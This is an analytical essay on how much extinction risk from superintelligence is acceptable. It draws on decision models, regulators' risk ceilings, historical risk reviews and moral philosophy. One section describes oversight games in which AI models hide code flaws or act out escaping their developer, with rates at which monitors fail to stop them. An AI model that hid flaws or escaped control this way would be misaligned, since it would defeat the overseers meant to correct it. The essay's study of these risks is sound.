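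Whether building superintelligence is more like Russian roulette or surgery depends on whether we consider one person or humanity as a whole. For a person of 80, surgery seems the better comparison. But humanity isn't dying of old age, since children replace the people who die, and it could last for a very long time without superintelligence. For humanity, declining to build it is much closer to putting down the gun, although nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics would still be dangers.

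### Who would get the gains

The average can rise even if most people gain nothing. Suppose a tenth of the population becomes ten times richer and everyone else stays as they are. With a risk aversion of 2, the average value of a life rises from 6 to 6.09 units. The break-even probability is then 1.5% for the population as a whole, but zero for the nine tenths who gain nothing. If the same total increase were shared equally, everyone would be 1.9 times as rich and the break-even probability would be about 7%.

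Life expectancy has the same defect. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the share of humanity expected to die when superintelligence is launched. His formula then also favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years, because the average is 42 years instead of 40, though hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

Poverty can make the gamble more attractive, however. A person who consumes a quarter as much as the average American has a life worth 3 units on the same utility function, and multiplying her consumption by ten would raise that to 6.6. Her break-even probability is 55%, compared with 13% for the average American. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of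 justice recommend, should therefore favor launching earlier. This assumes that the worst off would receive the medicine and the money, which a government could make a condition of going ahead.

### What a year's delay is worth

A patient who needs an operation can sometimes wait for a better surgeon, but if the world waits for safer AI, some people alive today will die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population.

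Suppose that a successful launch would end those deaths. A person alive today reaches the good outcome with probability 1 − p if the launch is now. If it comes a year later at a lower risk p′, the probability is 0.9925 × (1 − p′), since the person must first survive the year. The two are equal when

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)/0.9925

For p = 10%, p′ is about 9.3%. A year's delay is therefore good for present people if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A delay of ten years would have to bring the risk below about 3%. Even if waiting could remove the risk entirely, it would not pay to wait more than 14 years, by which time about 10% of people would have died anyway. (A constant death rate is generous to long delays, because the people who are alive today would be getting older.)

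Bostrom's model finds the best time to launch when the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. If p₀ is the risk now, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because that rate gives an average remaining life of 40 years. But in this formula m₀ matters only while people are waiting, and over the next few years about 0.75% of people will die annually, not 2.5%. The difference can reverse the advice, as it does in the second row of this table, for a risk that starts at 10%.

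| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | none | none |
| By 10% | none | 4.8 years |
| By 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |

In the last column, the delays are longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate speed, a pattern Bostrom also finds. If research makes hardly any progress, there is no point in waiting for it, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The choice therefore depends at least as much on how fast p would fall as on how high it is, but surveys and forecasts of AI risk provide far more information about the level than about the rate.

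Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system and can test it before its full release. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, probably for months or a few years. They should base the length of the pause on test results instead of fixing it in advance. A medical breakthrough that didn't require superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

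He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries, armies might continue development in secret, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If computers and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are reasons to expect a real pause to lower p less than an ideal one would, and a badly designed pause could even raise p.

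The results of such models can be fragile. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to cover pauses. An update in August 2025 reported that a coding error had made the model find choices better than similar alternatives instead of the best choice overall. With the error corrected, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

### Replies to Bostrom

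Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's model gives older people more reason to hurry than younger people, but they can oppose a launch without inconsistency if they think the risk is high and waiting would reduce it substantially. They may also care about more than their own survival.

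A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a related objection, writing that the calculation may be technically correct but assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it as a vague endorsement of acceleration. Ordinary people want more than a long, good life for themselves; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

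A reply in the same discussion accepted that the person-affecting stance may not be correct, but defended studying it as one part of a more complicated moral view. That approach is reasonable, and the paper says that it doesn't support any particular policy. But the reader's worry is also reasonable, because the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than the restrictions on it. The paper suggests that love for other people may roughly cancel out, since the young want their grandparents to live and the old want their grandchildren to be safe. It leaves out the wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died, which for many people may be the strongest reason not to gamble.

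### Counting future generations

Suppose that people who don't exist yet count as much as people who do, and that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size. Future people would then live about 10,000 years for every person alive today. If their lives would be equally good whether or not this generation gambles, we can add those years to both sides of Bostrom's calculation:

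p* = 1 − (40 + 10,000)/(1,400 + 10,000) ≈ 12%

The break-even probability falls from 97% to 12%, or to 0.14% if humanity would otherwise last a million years. It falls because the possible loss now includes everyone who would come after present people, while the possible gain for present people is unchanged.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that future lives would be equally good either way. That assumption is reasonable if declining now means a later generation builds superintelligence safely. If declining means nobody ever builds it, future people lose the long lives too, and counting them may not lower the acceptable risk at all. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, which also doubles the population. Someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing across all generations should then accept a risk of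 up to 50%. When he assumes a low discount rate, AI that only makes people richer justifies almost no risk, but AI that also halves the death rate justifies a risk of over 90%.

Future generations give a much stronger reason to delay superintelligence than to give it up forever, because they lose almost nothing if its benefits arrive a few decades late. If only people alive today count, a year's delay must lower the risk by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, but this falls to about 0.001 points if a million years of humanity's future count too.

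Waiting is less attractive if humanity might go extinct from other causes first. If those causes carry a 0.1% risk each year, a delay improves humanity's odds of survival only if it cuts a 10% AI risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points a year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two dangers and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder argues that selfish people, who care about their own survival, should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might just encourage them to launch earlier.

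Jones's calculations also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the first is much worse, because humanity would survive the second. Anyone who shares that view should set the acceptable risk lower than it is in his tables.

Giving full weight to the distant future would also, as *Longtermism's Limited Role* points out, require the present generation to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices. Few voters would accept this. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this view and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results, which count only people alive today, support that conclusion if the risk is near 1% and money can reduce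 it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Maximizing expected utility can lead to absurd choices when the stakes are large enough. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10^30 people by magic if you refuse. You think there is a one in 10^20 chance that he is telling the truth. The expected loss from refusing is still ten billion lives, more than the population of the Earth, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you find him even less believable, he can name a bigger number. This is the Pascal's mugging that Price had to answer. It is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a good reason to believe in God.

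Some people suspect that arguments about AI risk work in the same way. They would if someone put the probability of extinction at one in a trillion and made up for it by counting 10^30 future people. The same might be true of an argument for funding a project with a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe itself were quite likely. The project's chance of making a difference needs its own estimate, separate from the probability of the catastrophe.

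A 10% risk of extinction is high enough to take seriously. People take precautions against much smaller risks, and few would board an aeroplane that had a one in ten chance of crashing. Even counting only people alive today, a 10% chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of more than 800 million lives. Doubting the 10% figure is an objection to the estimate, not to multiplying it by the stakes.

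The case for taking the gamble can turn into a Pascal's mugging as well. With logarithmic utility, a 0.1% chance of infinite wealth would justify a 99.9% chance of extinction, because the value of wealth grows without limit while the loss from extinction is fixed. A ceiling on how good a life can be, as in Jones's models with a risk aversion of 2 or more, prevents this. It doesn't prevent the mugging in which the number of future people grows without limit. Preventing both also requires a ceiling on the total value of all lives, or some rule for ignoring extremely small probabilities.

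## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Regulators of nuclear plants and chemical works weigh costs and benefits case by case, but they also set in advance a level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, however useful it is. Such a limit rules out the riskiest activities without anyone having to work out a break-even probability, though someone still has to estimate the risk and decide where to set the limit.

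### How regulators choose a ceiling

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually requires no further precautions. In the middle region, people may run a risk for its benefits, but they must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

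HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the upper limit on a member of the public's risk of death at 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower limit at 1 in a million. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE combines a ceiling with cost-benefit analysis because cost-benefit analysis alone sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person, while a ceiling alone can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases.

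HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 because workers in the most dangerous jobs already faced about that much risk, and the limit for the public is a tenth of it. Neither limit comes from a theory of acceptable risk. Most industries keep risks far below these levels, and HSE remarks that its upper limits "rarely bite". In the late 1990s, for example, the yearly risk of dying from the use of gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000.

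HSE is stricter about things that don't exist yet. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the usual limit, because refusing permission costs much less than making existing homes safer. The same reasoning could support a stricter limit for superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet either, but people who expect it to cure most diseases would say that refusing it means giving up a large benefit.

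### When many people die at once

A limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many people would die together. The trade magazine IDM, reporting on the MIT Delphi study, says that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed a million people, or one person in 8,000, the average person's risk would be about 1 in 380,000 a year, which is well below HSE's upper limit.

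Regulators therefore also use FN-curves, which plot the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more at a single industrial site is intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. One common way to extend such a limit to larger accidents is

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer if a = 1, and a hundred times rarer if a = 2. Setting a = 2 suits someone who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths.

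| Deaths | Highest yearly probability if a = 1 | If a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 1 in 10^20 |

No regulator has adopted the limit in the last row. HSE based its figure for 50 deaths on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable. It warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam. Extrapolating it to eight billion deaths shows only that the limit should be lower when more people could die.

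### Comparing AI estimates with the limits

Hubinger's estimate in the Los Angeles Times of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out at about 1.05% a year. Because extinction kills everyone, each person's risk of dying from it is the same, about a hundred times HSE's upper limit for the public. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so on Hubinger's estimate AI would roughly double it. Under the FN-curve with a = 1, a site could impose at most a 1% annual risk of accidents that kill at least one person.

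The table makes the same comparison for the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Average yearly risk | Relative to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in a decade | 1 in 95 | 105 times |
| Median AI expert, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,560 | 3.9 times |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | about half |

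The superforecasters' figure falls in the middle region, where people may run a risk if they keep reducing it. But if all of their 0.38% fell within a dangerous ten-year transition, the average annual risk in that period would be about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times the limit.

One objection is that these limits were made for a different sort of number. The estimate of the risk from gas came from counting deaths, whereas Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. Carpenter and colleagues point out that when a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody can list the harms AI might do, and they argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the outcomes can't be listed.

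Engineers apply limits to the probability of events that hardly anyone has observed. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. No manufacturer tests an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from parts they can test. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence this way.

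A better reply starts with how far Hubinger's 10% estimate is above HSE's upper limit, which allows about a 0.1% chance of extinction per decade. By the earlier formula for flawed arguments, anyone who begins with 10% would have to be at least 99% sure that the reasoning behind it is wrong to get down to 0.1%.

Before HSE will call a risk tolerable, it also expects a proper assessment, based on the best available scientific advice where evidence is lacking. A developer who says that nobody can estimate the risk hasn't met that condition. HSE adds that when uncertainty is great, regulators may have to pay more attention to how bad the harm would be than to how likely it is.

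I think the reply succeeds when an estimate is far above the limit. It is much weaker when the estimate is near the limit, as the median superforecaster's is, because nobody can guess precisely enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 5,000.

### The Trinity test

People have occasionally tried to assess a risk to everyone before taking it. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. In a memoir quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, taken literally, sets the limit on acceptable risk at zero.

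The novelist Pearl Buck reported a less absolute limit after interviewing Compton in 1959. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later sources give different numbers. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times larger, and calls the story apocryphal.

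Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, did not remember any such probability. In an interview published as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that Emil Konopinski had shown in great detail why the atmosphere could not catch fire. Roughly, hot air would radiate energy faster than fusion could supply it. Enrico Fermi offered bets on the end of the world just before the Trinity test in July 1945, but Bethe said Fermi was joking to relieve the tension.

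Jason Matheny, then director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a more alarming version on its website. By one account, he writes, Fermi put the probability of ignition as high as 10%, and physicists calculated why it was impossible only after the test. The LessWrong post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* says that they had settled the question at Los Alamos and published the findings in 1946, with Edward Teller as an author. The report's date may explain the disagreement, since people often write up a calculation long after doing it. Bethe was there, so his version seems more likely, although he was recalling events from decades earlier.

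If Bethe is right, the physics gave no probability to compare with three in a million, and such a figure could only express how much Compton trusted the calculation. The written report recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

Compton's supposed limit was also not very strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

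### The reviews of particle colliders

The physicist Adrian Kent made this kind of calculation about particle accelerators. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it wasn't real, as well as evidence that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays with similar energies.

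One of the groups used such evidence to calculate that the probability of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million, which its members found reassuring. Kent replied in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that with six billion people alive, this bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The reviewers had tried to show that the risk was small, but they hadn't justified any level of risk as acceptable.

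To be consistent with the rules on radiation, Kent then found, the yearly risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10 billion, even if future generations are given no weight. Counting future generations, or giving extra weight to very large disasters, would make the limit many times stricter.

The bound of 2 in 100 million was an upper limit from one line of evidence, not anyone's best estimate, and the theoretical case for safety was much stronger. In 2008 a review of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN used similar arguments from cosmic rays and concluded that there was no danger. Kent's complaint still applies to anyone who calls a risk to everyone negligible without first saying what would count as negligible. AI developers are in a worse position than the collider physicists, who could point to billions of years of similar collisions in nature, because advanced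 AI has no comparable natural record.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote the oversight paper, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of their systems, as Compton is supposed to have done for his project. The paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. Tegmark told The Guardian that it isn't enough for companies to say they feel good about their systems. He hopes that if several companies calculated similar probabilities, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

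Engels and colleagues calculate something narrower. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger system called Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each player gets an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two ratings at that particular game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven.

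Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games. In one, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, the models act out a story in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it. The results show how quickly skill at each game grows with a model's general ability, which suggests how a Guard might do against a much more capable system.

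A weak Guard can improve its chances by checking a slightly stronger system, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the most powerful. Every stage has to succeed. In a game where hiding is enough harder than detecting, a Guard with 400 points less general ability could still have an even chance.

| Number of stages | Guard's chance at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
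| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |

Smaller steps make each stage easier but add another chance to fail, so here two stages are best.

Oversight did worse in the games that the models actually played. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of stages, it succeeded 9.4% of the time in the escape story, 10% with the hidden flaws and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer. It succeeded 51.7% of the time when the Guard judged a debate between two models, where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

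The Guardian reported that Tegmark's calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Oversight failed about that often in the escape and hidden-flaw games. But losing one of these games is very different from human extinction. The models acted out an escape only because someone told them to, and the calculation for several stages assumes that the stages are independent, but layers of safety may not be. Engels and colleagues call the games relatively simple and say their method could estimate the Compton constant once researchers apply it to more realistic settings.

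They also consider a risk that recurs with each new system. If each system carries a 1% risk and a new one arrives every month, the chance that humans are still in control falls to one half after 69 months, or less than six years. To keep the yearly risk within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, the risk from each monthly system would have to stay below about 1 in 120,000.

Tegmark proposes calculating the constant but doesn't say at what value a company should stop. In Buck's story, Compton had both an estimate of the probability and a limit above which he would not proceed.

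### Proposed limits for AI

Stuart Russell, who compares developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, has suggested in talks and interviews that developers should have to show that the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 100 million a year. The next table compares his figure with the other limits and shows how many deaths each would allow on average in a world of eight billion people.

| Basis of the ceiling | Highest yearly risk of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
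|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Russell's suggestion | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Kent's comparison with radiation rules | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extended with a = 1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

The strictest of these four limits is 80 million times lower than the loosest, so ordinary safety practice does not imply one particular limit for extinction. But Hubinger's estimate is above all four. The superforecasters' average of 1 in 20,500 a year is below the first limit and thousands of times above the second.

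In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using numerical limits less directly. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, from a capability threshold, which sets the capabilities at which a developer must add safeguards. They say a company should first define risk thresholds, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above them, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities, which are much easier to test.

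Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.01% yearly risk that someone uses its system to commit a mass killing with a biological weapon. It believes that 20 groups a year would try, and that a system able to guide them through the whole process would give each a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk would then be about 0.2%, which is 20 times the limit. The ability to give that guidance becomes the capability threshold, and a system that reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least 95% of the attempts. These numbers are invented, but a company that published its real ones would let outsiders see which to dispute.

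Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for having a risk threshold. A company that decides what risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate has a strong incentive to accept whatever risk was estimated. A common measure also lets a company compare different dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while tolerating a larger risk from weapons. However, a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and present estimates are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues don't want any decision to rest on them alone. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improved.

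### What the current rules require

Governments and companies have agreed that there should be limits but have mostly left the companies to choose them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by a system's capabilities, by estimates of the risk or in other ways.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the part on safety has to explain in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and each company defines its own risk levels. These have to be measurable and normally refer to what a model can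 do, though the company may add probability estimates.

The developers' own frameworks also base their thresholds on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024 and found that the companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and hardly considered how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make a threshold too strict, for instance if terrorists can't access the model. It can also make a threshold too loose, since nobody has checked how much risk remains just below it.

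OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A system is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm includes thousands of deaths. The framework requires safeguards at each level but doesn't set a maximum probability of harm once they are in place.

Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company removed the pledge in a February 2026 rewrite and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. HSE's ceiling, by contrast, applies even when a rival firm is taking the same risk.

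In its framework of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of certain dangerous requests and to lie less than half the time on an honesty test. Converting these limits on test behavior into a probability of catastrophe would require a risk model like the one in the bioweapon example. No leading developer appears to have published the highest probability of human extinction that it would accept.

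## When it is permissible to expose others to risk

Driving to the shops exposes strangers to a small risk of death, but few people think it is wrong. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger seems wrong even if the chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Philosophers who study risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm they haven't chosen, want a principle that gives the right answer in both cases. It should also help decide whether AI developers may expose everyone to a risk of extinction.

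Whether it is permissible to expose others to a risk depends on more than its size. An ambulance on an icy road may well endanger pedestrians more than playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person would endanger the sleeper if the revolver had one bullet and a million chambers, but only the roulette seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), it also matters who causes a risk, with what intention, and who benefits. A break-even calculation leaves out these factors, so a gamble with other people's lives may be impermissible even if it is favourable on average.

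### Risks that end well

If the gun doesn't fire, the sleeper is unhurt and has no bad memory of it. Someone who judges actions only by their actual results would have to say the player did nothing wrong. They would also have to approve of sending a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse, provided the bridge held.

Judging developers by results would be especially odd when the risk is extinction. Nobody would be left to complain if advanced AI caused extinction, and the developers would have harmed nobody if it did not. People can have a complaint only if exposing them to the risk itself wrongs them.

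The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that a risk of harm is itself a harm, because it takes away safe options. His argument, as *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* summarizes it, starts from Joseph Raz's idea that people need enough options to plan their own lives. Someone who lays traps in a field leaves you fewer safe ways across it, even if you never step in one of the traps. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, objects that a person at risk may have just as many choices as before, and that the risk only makes a bad result more likely.

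Oberdiek could answer that crossing the field isn't the same option once there are traps in it. That answer applies better to extinction than to roulette. A person can avoid a dangerous field but could not avoid a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

A simpler explanation is that killing the sleeper would be wrong, which gives the player a reason not to risk killing him, even if the sleeper loses nothing in the end. Drivers also risk killing people, so they have the same reason not to drive. Anyone who accepts this explanation still has to say when other reasons outweigh that reason.

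### A right not to be put at risk

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. People have a right not to be killed. If this right also ruled out every act that makes their death slightly more likely, it would rule out driving, and even making toast in a flat, because the toaster might start a fire that kills the neighbours. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it is one of the "notorious puzzles" that *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) tries to solve.

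Judith Jarvis Thomson considered the obvious repair, which is to say that the right covers only high risks. Playing Russian roulette on someone would then violate it, but making toast would not. Nozick found such a limit implausible, since people who take rights seriously usually think that stealing even a pin violates them. If a certain harm can violate a right however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk should have to reach some minimum probability to do so.

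A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk over more people. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A factory that exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1% risk of death violates their rights and kills ten of them on average. If a taller chimney spreads the pollution so that 100,000 people each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, the factory still kills ten people on average but violates nobody's rights.

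Everyone already bears the full risk of extinction, so developers can't spread it over more people, but they can divide it among more products. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2%, and he calls such a threshold a person's Faust parameter. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying the threshold to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. The threshold therefore has to cover AI development as a whole, but then each company can point out that its own share of the risk is small.

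A single threshold also treats a small risk of killing one person like the same risk of killing a billion. *Absolutist AI* (2023) raises this objection against rules that round small risks down to zero. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

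For AI, though, paralysis is a worry only if the risk is very small. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% can object to imposing that risk without objecting to everyday activities such as making toast, because the threshold needed to permit ordinary life would be far below 10%.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to save the right not to be put at risk by also considering the rights of the people who impose risks. A ban on every small risk would take away nearly all of everyone's freedom, including the freedom of those it was meant to protect. A ban on Russian roulette, by contrast, takes almost nothing from the player. A ban on superintelligence would end some researchers' project and lose some investors a great deal of money, but would leave them free to do almost anything else. Sick people who hope for new medicine might lose much more, but few rights theorists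 would say they have a right to a cure if others have to endanger strangers to find it.

Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to happen, instead of by how probable the harm is. If a toaster burns down a building, something has malfunctioned and investigators can look for an explanation, whereas nothing has malfunctioned if the revolver fires, because the bullet was in that chamber. This would explain why adding chambers doesn't make the game acceptable.

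On this measure, the permissibility of building superintelligence would depend partly on whether a takeover would count as a malfunction. If no company has a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger says is true of Anthropic, a superintelligence with harmful goals would hardly be a freak accident. People who expect alignment to be easy will think a takeover is more like the burning toaster.

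*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a related legal right, the right to life in international human rights treaties, to the danger of human extinction from AI. The paper also finds that human rights law permits the use of AI and may sometimes favour it as a means of protecting people.

### Asking for permission

Surgeons may expose patients to serious risks because the patients agree to them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver at an opening drawbridge who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he does ask the people he would endanger. Häggström remarks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a dangerous model might kill.

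However, getting everyone's consent is impossible. If every resident of a town had to agree before anyone could drive there, any of them could veto any driver, and soon nobody could do anything. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies, and he thinks AI companies need democratic approval instead.

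Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery on a dying patient also depends on the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Some people would accept the risk of developing superintelligence and others would refuse it, but developing it would expose them all.

Doctors operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that the patients would agree if they could. Some philosophers extend this reasoning to society and say that a policy is acceptable if people would agree to it in a fair situation. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they would have no idea how likely they were to end up there. Harsanyi assumed they would know what share of people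 would be in each position and would maximize expected utility.

Neither version settles much about AI. Rawls's choosers would compare the worst position with superintelligence and without it. If the worst position is that of someone who dies young, it exists either way, since children now die of diseases that AI might cure. Harsanyi's choosers would have to do a break-even calculation, which involves uncertainty about wealth, longevity and risk aversion. Not knowing their own position would make them fairer about the benefits but do little to change how they see the danger, because extinction kills people in every position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this thought experiment helps with real risks at all.

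Ronald Dworkin's objection to such arguments was that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement. If you would have sold your bicycle to a neighbour yesterday for $100, she still can't take it today and leave the money. The usual reply is that the thought experiment only tests whether a policy is fair. Even if that is right, a developer whose policy passes the test can't claim that people have consented to it.

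### Paying for the risk

Nozick also considered letting people impose some risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. For example, a careful driver who injures a pedestrian owes her money, and compulsory insurance makes sure she gets it. This condition can't be met if the harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to pay.

Developers would therefore have to pay in advance. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so if the payment rises in proportion to the risk, a 10% risk of death would require $1 million per person. Paying the roughly 340 million people in the United States would take $340 trillion, more than ten times the country's annual GDP. At the 0.38% risk that the median superforecaster gave in 2022, the payment would be $38,000 per person, or about $13 trillion in total. Even these payments would be enough only if people had no right to refuse them.

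In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm proposes that for harms money can't make good, it is wrong to impose a risk of more damage than people could realistically repair. Read strictly, this might forbid driving, since nobody can repair a death, but after a fatal crash other people can still look after the family and rebuild the junction. After extinction nobody would be left to do even that, which makes it about the clearest case for such a rule.

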